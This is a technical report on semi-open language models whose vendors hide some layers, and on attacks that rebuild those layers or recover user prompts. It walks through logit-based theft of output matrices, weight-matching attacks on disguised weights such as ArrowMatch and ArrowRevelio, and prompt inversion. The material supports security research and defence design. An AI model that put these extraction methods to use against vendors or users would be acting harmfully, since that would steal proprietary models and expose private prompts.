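# Recovery attacks on hidden transformer layers and the spread of recovery errors through depth

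## Models with some layers hidden and some public

A large language model is a stack of layers, each made up of learned numbers called weights or parameters. Anyone who has all the weights can run the model, copy it and train it further. Vendors have mostly either kept all the weights on their own servers and sold access, or published them all. In a semi-open model, some layers are public and run on the customer's machines, while the vendor keeps the others secret, usually inside protected hardware. A recovery attack is an attempt to rebuild the secret layers, or something that does the same job, from whatever the attacker can observe.

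How hard it is to recover hidden layers may depend on which layers the vendor hides. In *Enhancing the Resilience of LLMs Against Grey-Box Extractions*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) claimed to prove that an infinitely deep model has a "transition layer", and that hidden layers before that depth resist recovery better than those after it.

### From tokens to logits

Most current chat models are decoder-only transformers. They split input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and look up a vector for each token in an embedding table. Each layer in turn updates every token's vector, and this running vector is called the residual stream. Llama2-7B, a Meta model used repeatedly in the experiments on hidden layers, has 32 layers, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

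A layer never replaces the running vector. It adds to it, twice. If the matrix $X_\ell$ holds one row per token at the entrance to layer $\ell$, then

$$H_\ell = X_\ell + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(\mathrm{norm}(X_\ell)), \qquad X_{\ell+1} = H_\ell + \mathrm{FFN}_\ell(\mathrm{norm}(H_\ell)).$$

The norm step rescales each vector to a standard size. The attention term, Attn, moves information between tokens. For each token, the layer scores the relevance of that token and each earlier one, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted average of vectors computed from those tokens. In a decoder-only model, attention never uses later tokens. The feed-forward term, FFN, then processes each token separately, using matrix multiplications with a nonlinear function between them.

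After the last layer, the model normalizes the final token's vector once more and multiplies it by an output matrix, which gives one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The software then picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next one.

This design suits hidden layers because only one vector per token passes from each layer to the next. An engineer can split the model between any two layers, run the bottom layers (those nearest the input) on one machine and the top layers on another, and send a single matrix between them. However, a wrong value added by one layer stays in the stream, where every later layer reads it. In this report, a "hidden" layer is one whose parameters the vendor keeps secret, although textbooks use the term for any layer between input and output.

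### Why a vendor would hide only a few layers

The demand comes from customers who cannot send their data to somebody else's servers. *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* (Shirodkar, 2025) lists regulation, sovereignty, latency and data volume as the reasons. Shirodkar has a commercial interest, since he runs the Google business that supplies computing on customers' own sites, but customers' behavior supports his account. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, the aerospace company Northrop Grumman runs open models on servers cut off from outside networks, and the drug maker Novo Nordisk uses Anthropic's Claude but bans proprietary data from it.

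Many of these customers also want to fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on their own documents. A vendor's fine-tuning service requires them to upload those documents. Published weights let them fine-tune without uploading anything, but publishing gives the model to everybody, including people who will misuse it. In *Position: On-Premises LLM Deployment Demands a Middle Path*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) respond to this dilemma by arguing for putting the vendor's model on the customer's premises with part of it sealed. They point out that a model on the customer's premises could also be stolen through the hardware, since earlier researchers had extracted parameters and architecture from processors and memory.

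A vendor could seal an entire model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. The traditional objection is that this makes the model slow. Older TEEs run on the machine's main processor, which, as *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) explains, cannot match a graphics processor (GPU) at the large matrix multiplications that make up most of a transformer's work. In *SecureInfer* (2025), splitting the work between a TEE and an ordinary GPU cut the delay by a factor of 4.7 compared with the TEE alone, but the split version still took about twice as long as the GPU without protection. Together, these figures imply that a fully sealed model has nearly ten times the delay of an unprotected one. If sealing two or three layers gave the same security, the vendor could avoid most of the added delay, and the customer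 could fine-tune all the other layers.

Huang and colleagues call the overhead of sealing a whole model prohibitive, but that argument is weaker than it was. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports tests in which complete Llama2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters ran inside Intel's TEEs with less than 10% loss of throughput and less than 20% added delay. Those figures are for protection on a CPU, which is slower than a GPU to begin with. Recent GPUs also have a protected mode, and the same tests found a throughput loss of 4 to 8% on NVIDIA's H100. NVIDIA reports up to 98% of normal speed for its newer Blackwell chips in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. *EnclaveX* (2026) attributes the remaining slowdown to extra copying between trusted and untrusted memory, which matters less as batches get larger.

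The speed argument for semi-open models still holds for phones, cars and other devices without a protected accelerator, but it is now much weaker in data centers that can buy recent GPUs. There, the better reason for a semi-open model is the customer's freedom to fine-tune. That advantage may shrink too. In *NVIDIA and Google Cloud Collaborate to Advance Agentic and Physical AI*, Buck describes a fully sealed environment that keeps both prompts and fine-tuning data encrypted. Customers would still lack weights they can inspect and retrain however they choose.

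### Where to make the cut

Researchers have tried hiding layers at every depth, but earlier designs usually hid the top ones. DarkneTZ, a system from 2020, seals sensitive layers in a trusted execution environment (TEE), and Huang and colleagues use its name for a baseline that hides only the last decoder layer. A more extreme design leaves the customer a few bottom layers to fine-tune and runs all the deeper ones on the vendor's servers, with noise added to protect the customer's data. Huang and colleagues' baseline of this type, SAP-DP, hides 92.5% of Llama2-70B's parameters.

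Huang and colleagues recommend that the vendor hide the first layer or the first few layers and give the customer the rest. Their design, SOLID, hides at most 6.25% of the parameters in any of the four models for which they report that share.

A third possibility is a hidden encoder behind an API, the interface through which a customer's software sends requests to the vendor. The customer submits text, the encoder returns vectors, and the customer trains a small public model on them. The combined system works like a model with hidden bottom layers, except that the customer supplies the layers above instead of the vendor.

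Specialists in device security have criticized schemes that protect only some layers. *Amulet* (2025) reviews schemes that protect shallow, intermediate or deep layers and finds that all of them leave the other layers exposed. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) calls the strategy flawed because it exposes those layers and underuses the accelerator. Many newer systems instead run all the heavy layers on the GPU in scrambled form and keep the means of unscrambling them inside the TEE. Two examples in the review *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) are TransLinkGuard and CoreGuard, which shuffle the rows and columns of the weight matrices. An attacker on such a system faces disguised weights, which is a different problem from missing ones. Public pretrained models can help with both problems, though, and *TZ-LLM* (2025) notes that attackers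 can use them to compromise the disguise.

### What vendors had deployed by the end of 2026

OpenAI, Google and other companies sell access to hidden encoders, which turn customers' text into vectors. Software developers use these vectors for search and classification.

Vendors hide the entire model when it runs on customers' premises. Google announced in April 2025 that its Gemini models would run on customers' sites, and TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* described Gemini as the first proprietary frontier model available this way. SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* reported the general release, with several Singaporean government agencies among the early users. The weights stay hidden from customers. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* refers to protected virtual machines and remote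 attestation, a cryptographic check that the machine is running the approved hardware and software.

Anthropic and OpenAI followed in December 2026. According to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026), Amazon's cloud division, AWS, now offers both companies' models inside customers' data centers. The customer does not get a copy of the model. Enter.co's *Claude en centros de datos* explains that AWS installs and operates the machines while the customer supplies floor space and electricity. AWS gives its own assurance that operators have no access to the accelerators.

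None of these products publishes most of a language model's layers and seals the rest, and the arrangement seems so far to exist only in papers. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes the pressure behind it, a growing demand for laboratories to place frontier models on infrastructure that customers control. The article also describes a standard from the company OPAQUE that keeps the weights encrypted until the receiving machine passes attestation. Like the other products, this standard protects whole models. An attacker who has physically extracted a valid key from a chip can pass the check, a limit that applies to every scheme in this section. Recovery attacks are a separate danger that would remain even if the hardware were perfect.

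### What the attacker can see

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, describe the usual form of model theft: an attacker with only "black-box" access submits prompts, collects the answers and trains an imitation. They consider complete recovery of the parameters impractical for models with billions of them. With a semi-open model, however, the attacker may already hold more than nine tenths of the parameters.

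*MirageNet* (2026) sets out the common assumption that, when a model runs on a customer's device, an attacker can see everything outside the trusted execution environment (TEE) but nothing inside it. The attacker can therefore see the vectors that the public layers receive and compute, and also knows how the protection works. What the attacker can learn from this depends on where the model is split between the TEE and the public layers.

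| Arrangement | Weights in view | Outputs in view | Vectors in view at the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model hidden | None | Text; sometimes logits or probabilities for a few tokens | None |
| Top layers hidden | Bottom layers | Text; logits if the sealed part releases them or the output matrix is public | Those entering the hidden part; those leaving it if the output matrix is public |
| Bottom layers hidden | Top layers and output matrix | Text and every logit | Those leaving the hidden part; those entering it if the embedding table is public |
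| Hidden encoder behind an API | None of the encoder's | Only the returned vectors | Those leaving the encoder, often merged into one per text |

When the bottom layers are hidden, the public layers above them run on the customer's own GPU, so an attacker who controls the machine can read the hidden layers' exact output for each token of any prompt, as well as every logit. Hiding the bottom layers therefore conceals no more than hiding the top layers, and it conceals less if the output matrix is hidden along with the top layers. If hidden bottom layers really are harder to recover, the reason must be either how small errors change as they pass through the remaining layers or how hard the bottom layers are to learn.

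Huang and colleagues assume an attacker who is suitably strong in most respects. The attacker knows the architecture of the hidden layers and all the public parameters, can query the model at will, and sees both its final output and the vectors that the hidden part produces. However, this attacker starts the missing layers from random values. A real attacker might do better, because private models are often fine-tuned versions of public ones. In that case, the attacker could start from the public model's layers, which would closely approximate the hidden ones.

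### One line of work under several names

The research that introduced the transition layer exists in four versions, and its terminology changed between them. The earliest is a paper from a workshop on the safety of next-generation AI at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). In it, Huang and colleagues use the terms "grey-box extraction" and "privatizing" layers, and call their method for choosing which layers to hide EX-Priv. They tested it on three architectures and 16 benchmarks, and reported that hiding one well-chosen layer of Llama2-7B protected the model about as well as hiding all 32.

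A preprint of October 2024 renamed the method SCARA and called the threat a "recovery attack". The January 2025 revision turned the preprint into the position paper on on-premises deployment. It renamed the method SOLID (Semi-Open Local Infrastructure Deployment) and called the hidden layers "secured" layers and the threat a "distillation attack". Distillation usually means training one model to imitate another. The final version, *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025), appeared in November 2025 at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing. It keeps the SOLID name and covers five models with 1.3 to 70 billion parameters.

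From here on, this report uses the October 2024 terms, even for results from the 2025 versions. "Recovery attack" is the broader term because an attacker can also calculate some hidden parameters directly, without imitating the model. The recovery ratio, called the distillation ratio in the 2025 versions, is the rebuilt model's benchmark score divided by the original's. The recovery difficulty, called the distillation difficulty in those versions, is the model's loss when random layers replace the hidden ones, before any training.

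## What counts as recovering a hidden layer

An attacker who claims to have recovered a hidden layer could mean any of four things:

- Exact parameters: every weight in the rebuilt layer equals the original weight.
- Parameters up to a symmetry: the weights differ, but only by a change that never alters what the layer computes.
- The same function: the rebuilt model gives the original's output for every possible input.
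- Similar scores: the rebuilt model does about as well as the original on benchmarks.

A rebuilt layer that meets one of these goals also meets the goals below it on the list, but not necessarily those above it. Experiments on semi-open models mostly measure benchmark scores.

### Different weights, same layer

An attention layer multiplies each token's vector by a query matrix $Q$ and a key matrix $K$. The attention score between two tokens is the dot product of one token's query with the other's key. With the tokens as rows of $X$, all the scores together are $XQ(XK)^\top = XQK^\top X^\top$, apart from a scaling factor, so $Q$ and $K$ affect the scores only through the product $QK^\top$. Now take any invertible matrix $M$ of the right size, and replace $Q$ by $QM$ and $K$ by $K(M^{-1})^\top$. The product is unchanged:

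$$(QM)\left(K(M^{-1})^\top\right)^\top = QMM^{-1}K^\top = QK^\top.$$

Suppose $M$ multiplies by ten. Every number in the new query matrix is then ten times too large, an error of 900%, and every number in the new key matrix is off by 90%, but every attention score is still exactly right.

An attacker who sees only a layer's inputs and outputs therefore cannot tell which version the vendor has. Knowing would not help, since both versions compute the same function. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, call exact recovery a "strawman" for this reason. They studied simpler networks built with ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The output of such a network stays the same if one doubles a neuron's incoming weights and halves its outgoing ones, reorders the neurons, or adds a neuron that never contributes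 anything.

Transformers have further symmetries in attention, where each step uses several heads in parallel. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) lists the ways to change these heads without changing the model's output. One can reorder the heads, or apply the trick with $M$ to the value matrix, which produces the vectors that attention averages, and the output matrix, which writes the result back to the residual stream.

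Real models allow fewer choices of $M$ than the equation above suggests. The Llama models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates pairs of coordinates in each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. The rotation sits between $Q$ and $K$, so $M$ and its inverse cancel only if $M$ commutes with every such rotation. Within each pair of coordinates, $M$ may then only rotate and rescale, so multiplying by ten is still allowed. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) fully describes the symmetries that remain under RoPE.

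Llama2-70B also makes groups of query heads share one key matrix, so the heads in a group must share the same symmetry transformation. According to *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026), a layer with both RoPE and shared keys leaves $GD$ query and key parameters undetermined, where $G$ is the number of groups and $D$ the size of a head. A basic transformer layer with $H$ heads leaves $HD^2$ undetermined. Llama2-70B has 64 query heads of size 128 in 8 groups, so the count drops from about a million per layer to 1,024. RoPE does not act on the value and output matrices. *GaugeQuant* (2026) shows that applying a rotation to one and undoing it in the other leaves the layer's output unchanged, and each group can have its own rotation. Allowing any invertible matrix in place of the rotation leaves another 131,072 parameters per layer undetermined.

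A hidden layer with public neighbors is more constrained than a layer in a fully hidden model. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) describes a rotation of the whole residual stream that preserves the model's function if all the layers' weights change to match. In a semi-open model, the public layers' weights are fixed, so they determine the coordinates in which a hidden layer must read and write. The error in a rebuilt layer's output is therefore meaningful, but the error in its queries and keys may not be. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) gives an example of how comparing keys can mislead. Some software saves memory by discarding similar keys, and it can discard different tokens in two models that compute exactly the same function.

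Anyone measuring recovery should therefore compare outputs, or the product $QK^\top$ (with RoPE, the corresponding product for each distance between tokens). Comparing raw weights is probably less misleading when the attacker starts from a public ancestor, because both sets of weights began in the same coordinates. When the attacker starts from random weights, a large distance between the two sets is no evidence that the attack failed.

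### The same function on every input

Jagielski and colleagues define functionally equivalent extraction as building a copy $\hat f$ with $\hat f(x) = f(x)$ for every input $x$. They consider this the hardest goal that makes sense for an attacker limited to inputs and outputs, and they prove that it is infeasible for some networks. They construct a two-layer network of width $3k$ that is nonzero on only a fraction $p^{-k}$ of its inputs, where $p$ is the number of values each input coordinate can take. In the worst case, the attacker needs about $p^k$ queries to find those inputs. For 8-bit pixels, which take 256 values, and $k = 10$, that is roughly $10^{24}$ queries.

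Checking a recovered layer is also hard. Deciding from the weights of two networks whether they compute the same function is NP-hard in general, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that always works. Testing a recovered layer on examples cannot prove that it matches the original either, because a language model has too many possible inputs to test. Llama2-7B's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{45}$ sequences of ten tokens. An attacker who wants certainty needs an argument about the parameters, for instance that they match the original's up to a known symmetry.

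These are worst-case results, and they don't use the public weights and visible vectors that help an attacker on a semi-open model. The recovered layer also only has to match the hidden one on vectors that the layers below can produce, so two layers that differ only on other vectors are interchangeable in that model.

Jagielski and colleagues also cite a theorem showing that, for random networks, a broad class of learning methods needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of layers. This class includes stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train a network. The theorem concerns networks in which every layer is unknown and random, so it is little evidence that one or two hidden layers would be harder to recover deep in a trained model whose dozens of other layers are public.

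### Accuracy and fidelity

Most attackers settle for a copy that works on ordinary inputs. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish two ways to judge such a copy. Accuracy is the share of questions that the copy answers correctly. Fidelity is the share on which it agrees with the original, right or wrong. For a model that picks one answer to each question,

$$\text{accuracy} = \Pr[\hat f(x) = y], \qquad \text{fidelity} = \Pr[\hat f(x) = f(x)],$$

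where $y$ is the correct answer. The two conflict whenever the original makes a mistake, since a faithful copy repeats the mistake and an accurate one corrects it.

The right measure depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who wants a free substitute for a paid model needs accuracy, while someone who plans to attack the original needs fidelity. This is because an input that fools the copy is more likely to fool the original if the two make the same decisions. Fidelity also helps an attacker work out whether a particular document was in the original's training data.

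Researchers still use these categories. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) sorts attacks into functionally equivalent, fidelity and accuracy extraction, and cites a study in which the attacker had all the training data and the training settings. The best copy reached only 93.4% fidelity, so repeating the training does not reproduce all of a model's individual decisions.

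Researchers studying semi-open models have used these terms more loosely. Huang and colleagues say they assess a rebuilt model by both accuracy and fidelity. The attacker they describe wants to find weaknesses in the replica and use them against related models, which requires fidelity. But their main measure compares the rebuilt model's answers with the correct answers, which is accuracy. They also call replicas functionally equivalent when only the top layer was hidden, although on Llama2-70B those replicas kept an average of 78% of the original's scores. A replica that close is a serious loss for the vendor, but it isn't functionally equivalent as Jagielski and colleagues defined the term.

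### The recovery ratio and its floor

Huang and colleagues write the recovery ratio for a set $I$ of hidden layers as

$$R(I) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[s(\hat f_I(X), Y)\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[s(f(X), Y)\right]}.$$

Here $f$ is the original model, $\hat f_I$ is the model after the attacker has rebuilt the layers in $I$, and $s$ scores an answer to question $X$ against the correct answer $Y$. The top line averages over test questions, the data the attacker happened to collect, and the random initial values of the rebuilt layers. The bottom line averages over test questions only.

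The ratio can exceed 100%, so it does not measure fidelity to the original model. After an attack on Llama2-7B's hidden last layer, the rebuilt model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was 110% of the original's.

The low end of the scale is more misleading, because a ratio of zero is not what a useless model gets. PIQA is a test of everyday physical reasoning with two choices per question, so guessing gives a score of 50. Llama2-70B scores 80.69. When the attacker had to rebuild the two bottom layers, the rebuilt model scored 50.49, which gives a recovery ratio of 63%. That looks like substantial recovery from a model that was guessing. Subtracting the chance score $c$ from both gives a better measure,

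$$R_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{\hat s - c}{s_0 - c},$$

where $\hat s$ and $s_0$ are the scores of the rebuilt and original models.

| Llama2-70B layers hidden | PIQA score | Raw ratio | Ratio after subtracting chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 80.69 | 100% | 100% |
| Two bottom layers | 50.49 | 63% | 1.6% |
| All layers | 50.82 | 63% | 2.7% |
| Two top layers | 79.05 | 98% | 95% |

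Even the 1.6% is probably noise, since the attacker did slightly better with every layer hidden than with only two hidden. Correcting for chance barely changes the result for the top layers, so the gap between hiding bottom layers and hiding top ones widens. This makes Huang and colleagues' comparison stronger than it looks from their raw percentages.

The high score for the top layers does not establish fidelity, because two models can have similar scores and still answer many questions differently. Models that score 80.69 and 79.05 on a two-choice test could agree on anywhere from about 60% of the questions, if they never make the same mistake, to about 98%, if their mistakes overlap as much as possible.

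Guessing also sets a floor under the averages that Huang and colleagues report, which combine 17 scores from 16 benchmarks. Eight of the scores come from tests with fixed choices, on which a guesser gets between 30% and 67% of Llama2-70B's score. The other nine mostly require the model to write out an answer, a program or a missing word, and a guesser gets essentially nothing. Over all 17, guessing averages about 23% of Llama2-70B's score. The reported average was 21.73% with the two bottom layers hidden and 22.55% with everything hidden, so an average near 22% can mean that the attacker recovered nothing the benchmarks can detect.

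A rebuilt model can do worse than guessing. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the model with two rebuilt bottom layers scored 37.92, and a model with 92.5% of its parameters hidden and rebuilt scored 37.83, both far below the 50 expected from guessing. Both models probably gave the same answer, the less common of the two, to nearly every question, which would explain why their scores are so low and so close together.

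The floor also depends on the original model. On MMLU, which has four choices, an attacker who had to rebuild every layer got a ratio of 36.5% for Llama2-70B and 53.3% for Llama2-7B. The smaller model's ratio is higher because its original score is lower, so the same guesses make up a larger share of it, not because it leaked more. Raw ratios are therefore not directly comparable across different models or mixes of benchmarks.

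Huang and colleagues partly avoid the problem by comparing each arrangement with a fully hidden model. They look for the smallest hidden set whose ratio is at most 5% above the fully hidden ratio, and their appendix reports the difference between the two ratios. Since the fully hidden model is at the floor, subtracting its ratio removes most of the effect of guessing.

Correcting for chance cannot reveal recovery that the scoring misses. Llama2-70B was rebuilt with its two top layers hidden and tested on SQuADv2, a reading test. The rebuilt model kept 3% of the original's score when answers had to match the reference exactly, but 53% when partial overlap in wording earned credit. A rebuilt layer may also be much closer to the original than a random one is, even if the model gets no more answers right. Measuring the error in the layer's output, or the loss on ordinary text, would show such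 progress earlier.

### Recovering a user's text is a different problem

Several recent papers on "inverting" hidden states are about recovering the user's text rather than the layer itself. The attacker intercepts the vectors that pass between layers and tries to work out what the user typed. This can happen when a user's device runs the first few layers and sends the resulting vectors to a server, which runs the rest. The server's operator can often recover the text from these vectors, even though it is meant to stay private.

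Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden No More*, report near-perfect recovery of prompts from the internal vectors of models with public weights. Attention in these models covers only the current and earlier tokens, so the attacker can identify the prompt one token at a time by running candidate tokens through the model and checking which one produces the intercepted vector. The work therefore grows in proportion to the length of the prompt, not exponentially.

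The group's companion paper, *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (2025), reports a test on 1,000 prompts of up to 50 tokens, using vectors from six depths between layer 1 and layer 26. On Gemma-2-2B the attack recovered every prompt word for word at every depth, and on Llama-3.1-8B it recovered at least 99.7% of them at each depth.

Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, used gradient-based optimization to search for the input and recovered much longer texts. From the middle layer of Llama-3-8B, they recovered a 4,112-token medical prompt with a token-matching score (F1) of 86.88 out of 100. Their method got worse with depth. On short prompts to Llama-2-7B, exact recovery fell from 53% at layer 2 to 4% at layer 32.

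The decline probably reflects a difficult search rather than lost information, since Thomas and colleagues found almost no decline as deep as layer 26 in a similar model. Theory also supports this reading. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different prompts lead to different internal vectors. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that, under the conditions of that proof, the attacker's problem has a single correct answer and the only difficulty is computing it.

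A customer trying to recover the hidden layers of a semi-open model already knows the prompts and needs to find the function that turns them into vectors. Because of the symmetries, many sets of weights are equally correct. The prompt-recovery attack by Thomas and colleagues needs the weights before it can start, so near-perfect recovery of prompts from deep layers is no evidence about whether those layers' weights are easy to rebuild.

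Dong and colleagues also tested attackers who did not have the exact weights. In one test, the target was a medical model fine-tuned from Llama-3-8B, and the attacker trained Llama-3-8B further to imitate the target's internal vectors. On mental-health prompts, the token-matching score was 43, compared with 91 in a similar test with exact weights. When the target was Llama-3.1, which differs more from Llama-3, the score was 31. A rebuilt layer could therefore be close enough to the original to do well on benchmarks but still too inaccurate for reading other people's prompts this way.

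Another of their attackers used no weights. It collected pairs of texts and internal vectors from Llama-3.1 and trained a separate model to translate the vectors back into text. On short prompts similar to the training data, it recovered 61% exactly, with a token-matching score of 97. On longer prompts from a different collection, exact recovery dropped to 13%. This translator can't replace hidden bottom layers, because a replacement has to turn text into vectors, precisely enough for the public layers above to use them.

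Fine-tuning changes a model's internal vectors only slightly, so Dong and colleagues trained detectors to identify from these vectors which public model a private model was fine-tuned from. The detectors separated descendants of Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 almost perfectly. An attacker rebuilding the hidden layers of a semi-open model could use such detectors to choose which public model's layers to start from.

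## Recovering layers by calculation from outputs and related public weights

An attacker can calculate some hidden weights with linear algebra, without training a replacement. The output matrix is the easiest target because the model applies no nonlinear function between it and the logits.

### The output matrix

Let $h$ be the final token's vector after the last normalization, with $d$ numbers in it, and let $W$ be the output matrix, with one row for each of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary. The logits are $z = Wh$. An attacker who collects the logits for $n$ prompts and sets them side by side has

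$$Z = \begin{bmatrix} z_1 & \cdots & z_n \end{bmatrix} = WH,$$

where the columns of $H$ are the unknown final vectors. The rank of $Z$, which is the number of its columns that are not combinations of the others, cannot exceed $d$. Llama2-7B produces 32,000 logits per prompt, but all its logit vectors lie in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Someone who did not know the model's width could add prompts until the rank stopped rising, and the rank at that point would be the width. Rounding errors blur the picture slightly, so in practice one looks for a sharp drop in the singular values, which measure how far the data extends in each independent direction.

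The same data gives the output matrix $W$ up to an unknown linear map. A standard factorization of $Z$ yields $\hat W = WG$ for some invertible $d \times d$ matrix $G$. The logits cannot determine $G$, because $WH = (WG)(G^{-1}H)$. For Llama2-7B, $W has 131 million entries and $G$ has 16.8 million, so the factorization removes about 87% of the degrees of freedom in $W$. Normalization removes some more, because the last norm step gives every vector the same length if its learned scaling is counted as part of $W$, and only rotations and reflections preserve all those lengths. Using this constraint in full at width 4,096 would take roughly 8.4 million output vectors.

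Two groups applied the idea to commercial models in 2024. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the whole output matrix of OpenAI's Ada and Babbage models for under 20 dollars in queries and confirmed widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo but did not publish it, and they estimated that recovering the model's full output matrix would cost under 2,000 dollars. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, estimated that width at about 4,096, at a cost of less than 1,000 dollars.

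Both attacks worked on APIs that returned log-probabilities for only a few top tokens, because customers could also add a bias to any token's logit. An attacker could use the bias to push one token after another into the visible list, then correct for it afterwards. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response to make this harder, so the prices above apply to the APIs as they were in 2024. Against any hosted model, the attack depends on customers being able to see log-probabilities and influence which tokens they cover.

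For a semi-open model with hidden bottom layers, the calculation adds nothing because the output matrix is already public. It is useful when the vendor hides the top layers and the output matrix but still releases full logits. The attacker can then undo the output matrix and recover the final hidden layer's output vector for any prompt, up to the map $G$. That vector is a more direct target for imitation than the logits, but the attention and feed-forward weights that produced it remain unknown.

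### A private classifier on a public encoder

The calculation is more powerful when the attacker knows everything below the hidden layer. Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues (2021) studied this case in *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models*, where each target was a public pretrained encoder with a single private classification layer on top.

Suppose the encoder turns a text into a vector $h$, and the private layer gives class $c$ the score $a_c \cdot h + b_c$. Taking logarithms of the class probabilities $p_c$ undoes the softmax, up to a constant that is the same for every class:

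$$\log p_c - \log p_1 = (a_c - a_1)\cdot h + (b_c - b_1).$$

The attacker can run the public encoder, so $h$ is known, and each query gives one linear equation per class. The public encoder BERT-base produces vectors of 768 numbers, so 769 sufficiently different texts determine every unknown in these equations. This recovers the private layer up to a change that does not affect the softmax output. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues found that, with an unmodified encoder, a small number of ordinary-looking queries was enough to make a high-fidelity copy, which makes the attack hard to distinguish from normal use.

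Fine-tuning the encoder breaks the exact calculation. The attacker still computes vectors with the public encoder, but the private model now uses slightly different ones. If the rows of a square matrix $M$ are the attacker's vectors and the true ones are $M + \Delta$, then solving for a weight vector $a$ gives

$$\hat a = a + M^{-1}\Delta a.$$

The error can be as large as $\lVert\Delta\rVert\,\lVert a\rVert$ divided by the smallest singular value of $M$. Texts of one kind tend to have similar vectors, which makes that singular value small and the error large. Extra queries average out random discrepancies but not the consistent shifts that fine-tuning produces. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues therefore combined the algebra with a trained imitation. The combination did better than training alone with the same number of queries, but it did not give the near-exact copy possible with an unmodified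 encoder.

A vendor who hides only the last linear layer of a semi-open model is in the weaker of these two positions, because the attacker has exact copies of all the layers below it.

### Why disguised weights still resemble public ones

The remaining calculations start from weights instead of outputs. Most of them target schemes such as TransLinkGuard, which expose scrambled weights on the GPU. They work when the private model was fine-tuned from a public one, because fine-tuning changes the weights very little. *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the vision and language models it measured, this change was typically two to three orders of magnitude smaller than the weights.

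An attacker who has the public ancestor of a hidden model can look for the public weight column that points in the same direction as each disguised one. Shuffling the columns changes their order and rescaling changes their lengths, but neither changes their directions. Small changes from fine-tuning barely affect direction either. If fine-tuning adds a perpendicular change equal to 1% of a column's length, the cosine of the angle between the old and new columns is 0.99995, and even a 10% change leaves it at 0.995. By contrast, two unrelated random vectors in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero.

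Wang, Dong and colleagues used this principle in ArrowMatch, an attack published in *Game of Arrows* (2025). According to *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, they showed that five widely used lightweight schemes preserve the directions of weight vectors. ArrowMatch matches the disguised vectors to public ones by cosine similarity, then fits their lengths using the deployed model's answers. The attacker needs the public model from which the deployed one was derived, read access to the disguised weights on the GPU, and the ability to query the deployed model for labelled data.

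### ArrowCloak and its shared mask

The same authors proposed a defence, ArrowCloak, which bends each arrow before shuffling. It replaces column $w_i$ by

$$\bar w_i = p_i w_i + q_i v,$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are secret numbers that differ from column to column, and the mask $v$ is a secret combination of the private columns. The TEE can undo this cheaply because there is only one $v$. It multiplies the input by that single vector and subtracts the right multiple from each column of the GPU's result. For BERT-base, *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* puts this correction at 0.20% of the arithmetic that the TEE would need to do all the protected multiplications itself. ArrowCloak brought ArrowMatch down to almost the level of an attacker with no access to the weights.

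Wang and colleagues also argued that undoing the mask is as hard as Learning with Errors (LWE), the problem of finding a secret from linear equations that contain small random errors and hold only modulo some integer. Cryptographers believe LWE is hard. Proving that ArrowCloak is as hard to break requires showing that anyone who could break it could also solve LWE. Their argument went in the opposite direction, rewriting ArrowCloak's equation to look like LWE, with the fine-tuning change as the random errors. Their rounding step also leaves the two sides of the equation on different scales. *MOSAIC*, a separate July 2026 preprint by Chiang and colleagues, found fault with the same argument but did not attack the scheme itself.

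ArrowCloak's practical weakness, separate from its bad proof, is that it reuses one mask, which is also what makes it efficient. Hundreds of private arrows point in many directions, but their masks all lie along a single line, so the masks add up to a signal that dominates the exposed matrix. In August 2026, *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* presented ArrowRevelio, an attack that finds this dominant direction, removes it from both the public and the disguised arrows, and then matches what is left. In the worst layer of the three models for which the paper reports this measurement, the estimated direction was within 0.032 degrees of the true mask. The paper's theorem guarantees only that the error is at most about 2 degrees at the measured signal strengths.

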